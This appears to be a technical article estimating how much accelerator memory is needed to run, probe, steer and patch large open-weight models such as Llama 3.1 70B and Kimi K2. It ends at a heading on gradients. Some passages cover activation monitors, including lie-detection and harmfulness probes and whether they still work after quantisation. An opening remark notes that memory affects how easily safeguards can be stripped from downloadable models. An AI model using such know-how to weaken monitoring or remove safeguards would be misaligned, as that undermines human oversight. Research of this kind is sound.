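# How much accelerator memory it takes to analyse and modify the internals of large AI models

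## What fills the memory when a model only runs?

Large language models run on accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, and the chip can compute at full speed only on data held there. A model that does not fit in this accelerator memory runs very slowly or not at all, so the amount of memory often determines what a researcher can do with a given machine.

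Running a model takes the least memory. Studying its internals, which is called interpretability, or changing it, either by further training or by altering intermediate values while it runs, can require memory beyond what the model itself takes up. The extra ranges from almost nothing, for reading out the intermediate values at one point, to eight times the size of the model or more, for retraining all of it. The amount matters for safety research outside the big laboratories, and it affects how easily someone can remove the safeguards from a model that anyone may download. The baseline for these figures is the memory the same model uses when it only answers a prompt.

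The figures come from two models. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released on July 23, 2024, is old by the standards of late 2026, but its regular dimensions make the arithmetic easy to follow. Kimi K2, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, represents models with about a trillion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

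### One pass through the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computation from input to output, the model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 8,192 numbers in Llama 3.1 70B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, which is why researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

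A layer has two parts. In the first, attention, a token draws on the tokens before it. The layer computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token, compares the query with the keys, and mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. Several heads do this in parallel. The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each token separately. It widens the vector (to 28,672 numbers in Llama 3.1 70B), applies a simple non-linear function and narrows it again. On Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, a configuration file for a derivative of Llama 3.1 70B lists 80 layers, each with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

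An activation is any intermediate value that the model computes for a particular input. Layer 41 needs only the residual stream that layer 40 outputs, not the queries or widened vectors that layer 40 computed along the way. Ordinary inference software therefore overwrites those immediately, and the working space stays at about one layer's worth however deep the model is. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits per number, the residual stream takes 16 KB per token and a widened vector takes 57 KB. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the totals are 0.13 GB and 0.47 GB. Memory holds a few such buffers at a time, so one or two gigabytes is a fair estimate of the working space.

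Denneman, in *Understanding Activation Memory in Mixture of Experts Models*, places that peak in the prefill phase, when the model processes the whole prompt at once. Activations take up much less memory in the decode phase that follows, when the model produces one token at a time.

Inference software usually discards activations, but computing gradients requires keeping many of them for the backward pass. Some newer designs also keep a few even when the model only runs. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a model whose layers read the residual streams of earlier layers, so those streams have to stay available.

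### Weights and precision

The largest item is also the simplest to work out:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

In Llama 3.1 70B, the attention matrices of one layer hold 151 million parameters and the feed-forward matrices 705 million. Eighty layers make 68.5 billion. The tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into scores add 2.1 billion, for a total of 70.6 billion, which explains why the Hugging Face page for its sibling Llama 3.3 70B lists 71 billion, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, the weights come to 141 GB. The download agrees. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct Files* splits the model into 30 files, most of them 4.3 to 4.7 GB, apparently in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones. (In binary units the whole model is 131 GB, a common source of confusion.)

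Storing each weight in 16 bits is a convention, and quantisation reduces the total memory by using fewer bits. A typical 4-bit scheme divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores each weight as a 4-bit integer, with one scale factor per group. The software multiplies the integer by the scale factor when it needs the weight, which loses some accuracy compared with the original value. If the scale factor takes 16 bits, the scheme uses 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per weight.

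Published files are usually somewhat larger still, because a release labelled "4-bit" tends to mix formats. According to Raschka, the quantised version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra stores most of its feed-forward weights in 4 bits, some other parts in 8 and the attention projections in 16. Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, takes 2.22 TB in 16 bits, 1.17 TB in an 8-bit format and 626 GB in a 4-bit one, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The last figure works out at 4.55 bits per parameter. If Llama 3.1 70B kept its token tables at 16 bits and stored its other weights at that rate, it would take about 43 GB.

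Quantising the weights does not by itself reduce the memory that activations take up. Usually, the software expands the weights back to 16 bits in small pieces as it computes, and the residual stream keeps its full size.

### The key-value cache

Keys and values outlive their layer. Every later token will compare its query with them, and recomputing them for each new token would mean running the entire text through the model again and again. Inference software keeps them in the key-value cache, which grows with the text:

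cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B has heads 128 numbers wide, so the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or 0.33 MB. That makes 2.7 GB at 8,192 tokens and 43 GB at the model's maximum of 131,072. Each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, so companies with many users worry about the cache's size far more than a researcher who runs one prompt.

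Public guides get the number of key-value heads wrong. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, written for applicants to the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, multiplies by the number of attention heads, and University of Virginia's *Calculating GPU Memory Requirements* multiplies by the full width of the residual stream. Both formulas were right for older models, in which every query head had its own keys and values. In Llama 3.1 70B, eight query heads share one key-value head, so both overstate the cache eightfold. At full context they give 344 GB, more than twice the size of the weights, when the cache actually takes 43 GB, less than a third of the size of the weights.

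Newer designs shrink the cache further. Kimi K2 uses latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. SemiAnalysis traces Kimi K2's text architecture to DeepSeek-V3, where that vector has 576 numbers. At that size, 61 layers take 0.07 MB per token, about a fifth of Llama's figure, although Kimi K2 has fifteen times as many parameters. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a state of constant size, and only the other 24 have a cache that grows.

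### Why a mixture-of-experts model needs all its weights

Llama 3.1 70B is a dense model, in which every token passes through every weight. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers replace the single feed-forward network with 384 smaller ones, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the total as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32.6 billion. Kimi K2 therefore does less than half as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 70B.

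Using only some of the experts for each token saves no memory. The router chooses experts separately in each layer, based on the residual stream at that point, so nobody can tell in advance which experts a text will need. Each token uses one in 48 of the experts in a layer. If the router spread its choices evenly, 200 tokens would use over 98% of them. Real routers are less even, but a prompt of a few thousand tokens still uses most of the model.

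The dimensions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card for the spring 2026 version, show that almost all the weights are in the routed experts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters, so the 384 experts in each of 60 layers hold 1.01 trillion in total. Moonshot AI releases these weights as 4-bit integers, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* gives the group size as 32. At 4.5 bits each, they take 571 GB. The remaining 12 billion or so parameters, at 16 bits, add 24 GB, for a total of about 595 GB. Counting from the dimensions gives 1.03 trillion parameters in all, slightly below the quoted 1.04 trillion. Applying Ergo's ratio of 4-bit to 16-bit size to Kimi K2 gives nearly the same memory total.

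Kimi K2.6 would need 2.08 TB in 16 bits. This figure matters in practice because some work on a model starts by undoing the quantisation. For example, the developer of the NVFP4 version expanded the released weights to 16 bits before compressing them to NVFP4, a different 4-bit format.

These sizes also hold for later models in the family. Kimi K2.7 Code, dated June 12, 2026 in *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), has the same architecture as K2.5 and K2.6.

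Kimi K2 is no longer among the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5. Either model would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits and about 1.5 TB at 4 bits. The next largest are Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, both listed in an AWS deployment reference. Several other recent releases are close to Kimi K2 in size. Mistral released Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon launched Ergo on December 1 (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).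 A trillion parameters is a fair estimate of the size of a well-funded open release at the end of 2026.

### Overhead

Each process that uses a GPU also loads libraries and sets aside scratch space, which together take 0.3 to 1 GB according to NAIRR. The software framework also keeps memory it has freed so it can reuse it faster. When NAIRR ran GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, it measured 1.53 GB in use, 1.67 GB reserved by the framework and 1.8 GB in the GPU's own monitoring tool.

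For planning, NAIRR adds 15% to weights and cache, plus 1 GB. The University of Virginia multiplies the weights by 1.2 and adds the cache on top. For Llama 3.1 70B with 8,192 tokens of context, which take 2.7 GB of cache, the two rules give 166 GB and 172 GB. Both are generous, since the known overheads (a couple of gigabytes of activations and up to 1 GB per process) come to far less than the 20-odd GB of margin. The rest allows for memory breaking up into unusable gaps. Denneman argues that mixture-of-experts models need a larger allowance because routing creates many small allocations that vary with the input. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and the problem will be smaller in software that groups tokens by expert.

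A monitoring tool can overstate how much memory a model needs to run. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reserves a fixed share of each accelerator's memory at startup and uses what the weights don't fill for the cache. The accelerator therefore looks nearly full even when it is running one short prompt.

### Fitting a model onto real hardware

No single accelerator holds 595 GB, so users of large models shard them, or split them across several accelerators. They can give each accelerator a run of consecutive layers, so that only the residual stream has to pass from one to the next. They can also cut every matrix into slices, which keeps all the accelerators busy at once but makes them exchange results within every layer, over fast links. With mixture-of-experts models, they can put whole experts on different accelerators. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) spread the 896 experts in each layer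 of Kimi K3 this way, with 112 per accelerator on eight accelerators, 56 on sixteen and 28 on thirty-two. Each accelerator also kept its own copy of the shared experts. Sharding reduces the memory needed on each accelerator, but the total stays the same or grows a little.

The table gives nominal capacities and the number of accelerators each model needs to process one text of 8,192 tokens. The counts allow weights and cache to fill up to 85% of the memory, the setting in the instructions for Kimi K2.6 NVFP4. The last row is a desktop computer whose processor and GPU share up to 512 GB of memory, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

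| Accelerator | Type | Memory | Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | Kimi K2.6, as released | Kimi K2.6, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 or H100 | data centre | 80 GB | 3 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| NVIDIA H200 | data centre | 141 GB | 2 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| NVIDIA B200 | data centre | 180 GB | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| AMD MI300X | data centre | 192 GB | 1 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| NVIDIA B300, AMD MI355X | data centre | 288 GB | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
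| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | workstation | 96 GB | 2 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | consumer | 32 GB | 6 | 2 | 22 | 77 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | desktop | up to 512 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

These are minimum counts. Slicing matrices works best when the number of accelerators divides the number of heads, so in practice three H100s are rounded up to four, and five H200s to a standard server with eight. The capacity of one H200 equals the weights of Llama 3.1 70B almost to the gigabyte, so it has no room for anything else. The Kimi column can be checked against the NVFP4 instructions, which split the model over four accelerators. At 85%, each of those needs about 175 GB, which a B200 just provides.

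Someone with fewer accelerators can still use offloading, which keeps part of the data in the host computer's ordinary memory or on disk and copies it to the accelerators when needed. This is slower. Generating one token with Llama 3.1 70B requires reading all 141 GB of its weights. Data-centre accelerators can read that much from their own memory in a few hundredths of a second, but copying it over the link from the host, at about 64 GB per second on recent machines, takes 2.2 seconds. Offloading slows the processing of a long prompt much less, because the weights are copied once for all its tokens. With 8,192 tokens, the copying takes roughly as long as the arithmetic, so offloading is more reasonable for analysing a fixed text than for holding a conversation.

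Mixture-of-experts models also suit a variant in which the experts stay in host memory and the host's processor runs them. KTransformers, one of the programs Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K2.6, works this way. For each new token, the processor reads about 12 GB of the 571 GB of expert weights.

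## How much memory does reading or steering activations add?

Ordinary inference software overwrites most activations almost as soon as it computes them. To study them, a researcher chooses hook points, which are places in the model where software can read or alter activations, and the software keeps copies of the activations at those points. The weights, key-value cache and working space stay the same size, so all the extra memory goes to the copies. The amount depends on which activations the researcher keeps and for how many tokens.

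### The size of stored activations

For activations that are vectors, the formula is:

stored activations = tokens × width × layers × activation types × bytes per number

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate the memory needed to store activations for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. They count three types of activation in each layer: the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream after the layer has added both. Each type has 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, so storing one type across all 80 layers for a 1,500-token text takes 1.97 GB. All three types together take 5.9 GB, about 4% of the 141 GB of weights.

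Many studies store much less. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as harmful intent, from an activation. It often uses only the activation from one layer at the last token of the prompt, which in Llama 3.1 70B is a single 16 KB vector. A linear probe's weights take another 16 KB.

Researchers can lose that saving in PyTorch, the framework behind most of this software, because selecting the last token's vector from a layer's output creates a reference to the whole output instead of copying the vector. PyTorch can't free any of that output while the reference exists. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, saving a 16 KB vector therefore keeps 134 MB per layer in memory unless the researcher copies the vector explicitly.

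The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a model with more parameters can need less memory for saved activations. Kimi K2 has fifteen times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but its residual stream is narrower (7,168 numbers) and it has fewer layers (61), so saving the residual stream at every layer takes 0.87 MB per token, compared with 1.31 MB for Llama. For 1,500 tokens, Kimi K2 needs 1.3 GB, which is 0.2% of the 595 GB that Kimi K2.6 takes up as released.

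In small models, saved activations can take more memory than the weights. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* compares two capture tools on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. One saves the residual stream at 37 points in the model. DMI's own tool saves about 438 tensors per forward pass, including queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs, or about 13 times as much data per token. Qwen3-4B's residual stream is 2,560 numbers wide, so the smaller set takes 0.19 MB per token and the larger about 2.5 MB. For 8,192 tokens, the larger set would take 20 GB, more than twice the 8 GB that the model's weights take in 16 bits.

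The table applies the same arithmetic to Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits per number. The last three rows are explained below.

| What the researcher keeps | 1,500 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer, last token | 16 KB | 16 KB |
| Residual stream, one layer, all tokens | 25 MB | 134 MB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 1.97 GB | 10.7 GB |
| Three activation types, all layers | 5.9 GB | 32 GB |
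| Widened feed-forward vectors, all layers | 6.9 GB | 38 GB |
| Queries and keys, all layers | 2.2 GB | 12 GB |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary, all layers | 31 GB | 168 GB |
| Attention patterns, all heads and layers | 23 GB | 687 GB |

Whether a row fits in memory depends on how much room the weights leave. If 85% of a single B200's memory is available for use, about 11 GB remains after the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and the cache for 1,500 tokens. That is enough for the three activation types but not for the vocabulary scores or the attention patterns. At 8,192 tokens, even the residual stream of all 80 layers does not fit, and the software has to move it elsewhere during the run.

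### Predictions over the vocabulary

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the steps that normally follow the last layer (normalisation and the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary) and applies them to the residual stream of earlier layers. The result shows roughly which token the model would predict if it stopped there, and comparing layers shows where a prediction takes shape. Early layers often give nonsense because their vectors do not yet match what the final matrix expects. (Trained lenses correct for this with a small learned map per layer.)

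The vocabulary of Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, so each set of scores is nearly 16 times as long as the vector it came from. Storing the scores for 1,500 tokens at 80 layers takes 31 GB.

Almost none of that memory is necessary. Desai and colleagues save only the vectors while the model generates text, and compute the scores afterwards. If the software handles one layer at a time, the scores for 1,500 tokens take 0.4 GB, and it can then discard all but the few highest at each position. If it keeps three tokens per position, the final record for all 80 layers is about 3 MB.

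Their version computes probabilities over the kept tokens only, so a token with 3% of the full distribution would appear as 60% if the other two kept tokens had 1% each. Saving one more number per position, the total over the whole vocabulary, would fix this and would take half a megabyte.

### Attention patterns

An attention pattern is the table of weights that one head assigns: for each token, how much it draws on each of the tokens before it. The table has one row and one column per token, so its size grows with the square of the length:

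attention patterns = layers × heads × tokens² × bytes per number

The attention patterns of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each, take 23 GB at 1,500 tokens and 687 GB at 8,192. The vocabulary scores take more memory than the patterns up to about 2,000 tokens, and less beyond that. Sharing key-value heads shrinks the key-value cache eightfold but doesn't shrink the patterns, because each of the 64 query heads in a layer has its own. Nearly half of each pattern is zeros, since a token can't attend to later ones, but ordinary software stores the full square. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the pattern of one head in one layer takes 34 GB.

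Fast attention code, of which FlashAttention is the best-known example, avoids these tables altogether. The output of a head for one token is a weighted average of values:

output = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sⱼ measures how well the token's query matches key j, and vⱼ is that key's value. The code loads a block of keys and values into the small on-chip memory, adds that block's terms to the two sums, discards the scores and moves on to the next block. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the sums when it finds a larger one, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. After the last block, it divides one sum by the other. The result is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding, but that table never exists in accelerator memory. For this reason, according to DMI, neither of the tools it compares can read attention patterns unless the user changes the attention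 code.

A researcher who uses fast attention therefore can't directly see which earlier words a head draws on, often the first thing to check when working out what the head does. Experiments on the attention pattern, such as setting one attention weight to zero and watching the output, usually also require different code.

One way around this is to switch to slower code that writes out the tables of attention weights. The code needs room for one layer's tables at a time, which take up 8.6 GB at 8,192 tokens, or about 17 GB if it computes the weights in 32 bits. Memory use reaches this peak in every layer, even if the researcher keeps only one head's pattern.

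The other way is to run the fast code, save the queries and keys, and compute only the patterns of interest afterwards. At 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys of all layers take 12 GB, compared with 687 GB for all the patterns. One head's pattern computed from them takes 134 MB, and a single row, which shows how one token's attention is distributed, takes 16 KB. The software must save the queries and keys after the model has encoded the tokens' positions in them, or the patterns will be wrong. This method works for reading patterns but not for altering them during the run.

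### Capturing activations in a model split across accelerators

Reading an activation takes a few lines of code when the model runs on one accelerator. It takes several steps in serving programs such as vLLM, which run large models by splitting them across accelerators and process many requests together. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes these steps for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the company ran on eight GPUs with SGLang, a program similar to vLLM.

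The first decision is where to place the hook. When the software splits every matrix across accelerators, each one computes only part of the activation. The accelerators then add their parts together, which leaves each with an identical copy of the residual stream. Goodfire reads the residual stream just after the sum at the end of a layer, so it needs no code to assemble the pieces and only has to save one copy. The accelerator that makes this copy needs enough free memory for it, and spare memory on the other seven does not help.

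Next, the software has to work out which token belongs to which request. Serving programs join tokens from unrelated requests into one long sequence and split long prompts into chunks, so one document's activations can arrive in several pieces, mixed with those of other documents. Goodfire attaches a small record of each token's request, position and chunk to every captured batch, and later uses it to reassemble each document's activations.

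The activations then have to leave the accelerator without holding up the model. Goodfire first copies them to a staging buffer that it has set aside in accelerator memory, which is fast because the data stays on the chip's own memory. A separate thread moves them from there to the host's memory, and another writes them to disk. At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reports for one eight-GPU machine, one layer of Kimi K2 produces 0.2 GB per second, a small fraction of what the link to the host can carry. The accelerator only ever holds what is waiting in the buffer. For a chunk of 8,192 tokens that is 117 MB, however many billions of tokens the researcher processes. (Such activation datasets are mostly a problem for disks.)

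Projection to the vocabulary comes last, when the model no longer needs the accelerators, or on a different machine.

vLLM itself has a built-in way to do this from version 0.18.0 on. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains why even brief storage on the accelerator is awkward. Four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, and a server has to reserve such space in advance for all the requests it is handling. The developers' solution is to treat the activations as if they were part of the key-value cache of a second, dummy model. vLLM then manages their memory automatically, but each saved layer takes space that the real cache could have used. For Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream of one layer takes 16 KB per token, four times as much as that layer's keys and values.

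The built-in method saves activations only for the prompt's tokens, not for those the model generates, and it works on a single machine. *vLLM Hook* reports that its plugin, which also captures activations, avoids the accelerator memory the built-in method uses, and that capturing only the last token takes the same time however long the prompt is.

Desai and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They slice the model across accelerators, save one vector per layer for each token as the model generates it, and keep the ordinary cache to avoid a second pass. The design is sound and the storage formula can be checked by hand, but the benchmarks should be treated with caution. One table's caption still reads "Replace dummy values with measured results". The text gives 75 seconds for a 1,500-token run of Llama 3.1 70B, while a table gives 61. The lower figure is faster than the hardware allows,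 because generating each token requires reading all the weights. The four workstation cards they used can each read 768 GB per second from memory, so 1,500 tokens take at least 68 seconds. Another table gives steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

### Tools for very large models

vLLM-Lens, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2026, makes this kind of capture available as an add-on to vLLM. Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, explains the design. The user adds a setting to an ordinary request, naming the layers to read or the vectors to add. The plugin looks up where each request begins and ends in the current batch and applies each operation only to the tokens of the request that asked for it. It reads the residual stream on one of the accelerators that hold identical copies, then moves the data to the host's memory and compresses it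 without loss. It works with matrices sliced across accelerators and with layers spread across several machines.

Its developers measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 responses with the 2022 model OPT-30B on one GPU while saving the residual stream at one layer for every token. The run took about 20% longer than with plain vLLM. It was still 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for running open-weight models, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers learn on.

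They also timed larger models on machines with four H100 GPUs each. The task was to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-play.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

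Kimi K2.5 has more parameters than GLM-5 but takes less memory, because most of its weights are stored in 4 bits. The sixteen 80 GB GPUs have 1,280 GB in total, more than twice what its weights need, so nearly all of the rest could go to the cache. Nothing in the table suggests that reading activations increased the number of GPUs used.

The developers note that they tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster where they ran the comparison, which may favour it. They also report that a development version of NNsight, its closest rival, matched it on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. vLLM-Lens reads and alters only the residual stream, so anyone who wants individual heads or the widened feed-forward vectors has to extend it or use a slower tool.

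interp-engine covers more of the model. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model internals, released it as open source in August 2026. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, lists 34 hook points with the same names in every supported architecture, so that a study can compare the same quantity across models. It also runs on vLLM by default. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4-Flash, and about 7 times the speed in a demonstration that applies one particular lens to the same model. The second figure is probably closer to what a researcher would notice, since it includes the analysis. Both come from the developer, who has published the benchmark results and the scripts that check the engine's outputs against other tools on more than 50 models.

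interp-engine also includes a memory calculator. The user picks a model, a way of running it and the hook points to read, and the calculator finds the smallest suitable GPU and shows how weights, cache and other items fill its memory. It also estimates how many requests will fit at once. In Lin's example, the user wants the residual stream and the attention outputs of Qwen 3.6-27B and chooses the fastest mode, which takes more memory than the alternatives. Planning rules such as NAIRR's have no term for hook points, so a calculator of this kind fills a real gap for researchers applying for computing time.

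### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength. The software can write the result over the original activation, so the only new data is the vector. For one layer of Llama 3.1 70B that is 16 KB, and separate vectors for all 80 layers take 1.3 MB. If the model runs on several accelerators, each needs its own copy of the vector, because each holds a copy of the residual stream and all those copies must change in the same way. Cooney notes that this is why vLLM-Lens steers on every accelerator that shares a layer but reads from only one.

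Finding the vector takes little more memory. The usual method runs the model on two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts one set's average activation from the other's. The software can keep running totals instead of storing every activation. At 32-bit precision, two totals per layer take 5 MB for the whole model, regardless of the number of examples.

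More elaborate steering methods also need little memory. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) groups the activations of toxic and non-toxic comments into 32 clusters each and gives each toxic cluster its own direction. Each token then receives a mixture of these directions, weighted towards the clusters nearest to it. At the highest strength he tested on both models, toxicity was 37–39% lower than with a single vector in Gemma-2-2B and 51–61% lower in Granite-3.1-2B. The method stores the centre and direction of each toxic cluster, 64 vectors in all, which would take 1 MB per layer at the width of Llama 3.1 70B.

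Steering can increase memory use by preventing runs from sharing a cache. Adding a vector at one layer changes the keys and values in all later layers, so a run that steers the prompt can't reuse the cache of an ordinary run. Trying ten steering strengths at once on the same 8,192-token prompt takes ten caches, or 27 GB, whereas ten ordinary continuations could share one 2.7 GB cache for the prompt.

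### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation matters for a result. The model first processes one prompt while the software saves its activations. It then processes a second prompt that differs in an important detail, and the software replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first run. If the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer, the activation carried relevant information.

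The prompts are usually short. For 20 tokens, the residual stream at all layers of Llama 3.1 70B takes 26 MB. Time is a bigger constraint than memory, since replacing the activation at each position and layer separately takes 80 × 20 = 1,600 runs. Running a hundred of them at once adds only 0.7 GB of cache. Gradients can estimate the effect of all these replacements in a few passes, but the backward pass needs additional memory.

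The memory needed also depends on which activations the researcher replaces. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B with a quantised version of itself by patching values from the original into the quantised one. Replacing a head's output or its value vectors takes memory proportional to the length of the text. Replacing only the attention pattern requires storing that head's full table of attention weights, with an entry for every pair of tokens, and using attention code that accepts the table as input.

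To compare two versions of a model in this way, a researcher can run the first, save its activations to the host, unload it and then load the second. For Llama 3.1 70B, the weights then take at most 141 GB, instead of the 184 GB needed to hold the 16-bit and 4-bit versions together.

### Do findings from a quantised model hold for the original?

Since reading and steering activations add so little memory, the weights remain the main obstacle, and quantisation is the obvious way to shrink them. However, a researcher who quantises the weights risks studying a slightly different model. This risk does not arise in the same way for Kimi K2.6, because its released weights are already in 4 bits. Expanding them to 16 bits changes how the software stores them but not their values.

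Broad directions in the residual stream seem to change little under quantisation. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed steering vectors separately in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The 8-bit vectors had similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors 0.945 to 0.990. When they steered sentiment equally far in each version, the 8-bit models lost about as much mathematical ability as the 16-bit models. The 4-bit result was inconclusive. In one model, Mistral 7B, 4-bit quantisation without steering reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5%, a far larger drop than steering caused.

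A high cosine is hard to interpret by itself. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that two estimates of the same direction, from different examples in the same model, don't agree perfectly either. Their expected similarity is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of examples per class, d is the width of the vector, and ρ is the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 89 examples per class, this gives 0.982. A similarity of 0.98 between the original and the quantised version would therefore look like ordinary sampling noise. Varshney measured 0.9999 at 8 bits, which gives no sign of change. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.965, below what noise within the 4-bit model could explain, so the direction had really turned, by about 15 degrees. That is a small angle for steering, since a vector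 that is off by 15 degrees still has 96% of its length along the intended direction.

To test whether a tool made for the original model works on the quantised one, Makarov fitted his clustered steering on the 16-bit versions of the two small models and applied it to 4-bit versions. It worked about as well as steering fitted on the 4-bit versions themselves. According to his confidence intervals, the transfer added at most 14% of the toxicity that a single vector would have left.

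Probes also transfer well to quantised models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for harmfulness, private information and two other properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to quantised versions of those models. Across 840 combinations of probe, layer and quantisation method, the median loss of accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, where accuracy is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. No probe became unusable. Fine-tuning the models reduced accuracy far more, with large drops in over 40% of cases.

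This measure doesn't detect when quantisation shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but leaves a fixed alarm threshold in the wrong place. In an artificial example by Varshney, such a shift reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%. A researcher who moves a probe between versions of a model should therefore reset the threshold.

Findings about individual neurons are less certain. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic change in neurons at 4 or 8 bits. The share of neurons that stay near zero on all inputs barely changed, while the number that contributed strongly to predictions fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B at 4 bits and rose slightly in a smaller Qwen model. However, they only counted neurons and did not check whether the same ones were in each group before and after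 quantization, so similar totals could include different neurons.

A second study by Duan, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), compares the original and quantised models feature by feature. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. Duan ran the same text through both models and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two had a correlation above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of features survived at 8 bits, 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits. At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than the original even though 19% of its features had degraded, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the internals are intact.

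The 4-bit figure probably overstates the damage in practice. Duan used one scale factor per matrix row, which is much coarser than one for every 32 weights, and the resulting model was clearly worse at predicting text. Still, claims about specific features need checking at 4 bits, though claims about broad directions may not.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the transfer experiments take findings from the original model and test them in the quantised one. A researcher short of memory needs to do the reverse, inferring from findings in the quantised model what holds in the original. The order makes no difference for cosines and correlations, but it might for probes and steering.

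Searching for a finding may take thousands of runs, but these can use the 4-bit model. Only the final test has to use the original model, and offloading is fast enough for that. Copying takes 2.2 seconds per forward pass, so testing 1,000 prompts one by one on Llama 3.1 70B adds about 37 minutes.

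## Why do gradients need so much more memory than a forward pass?

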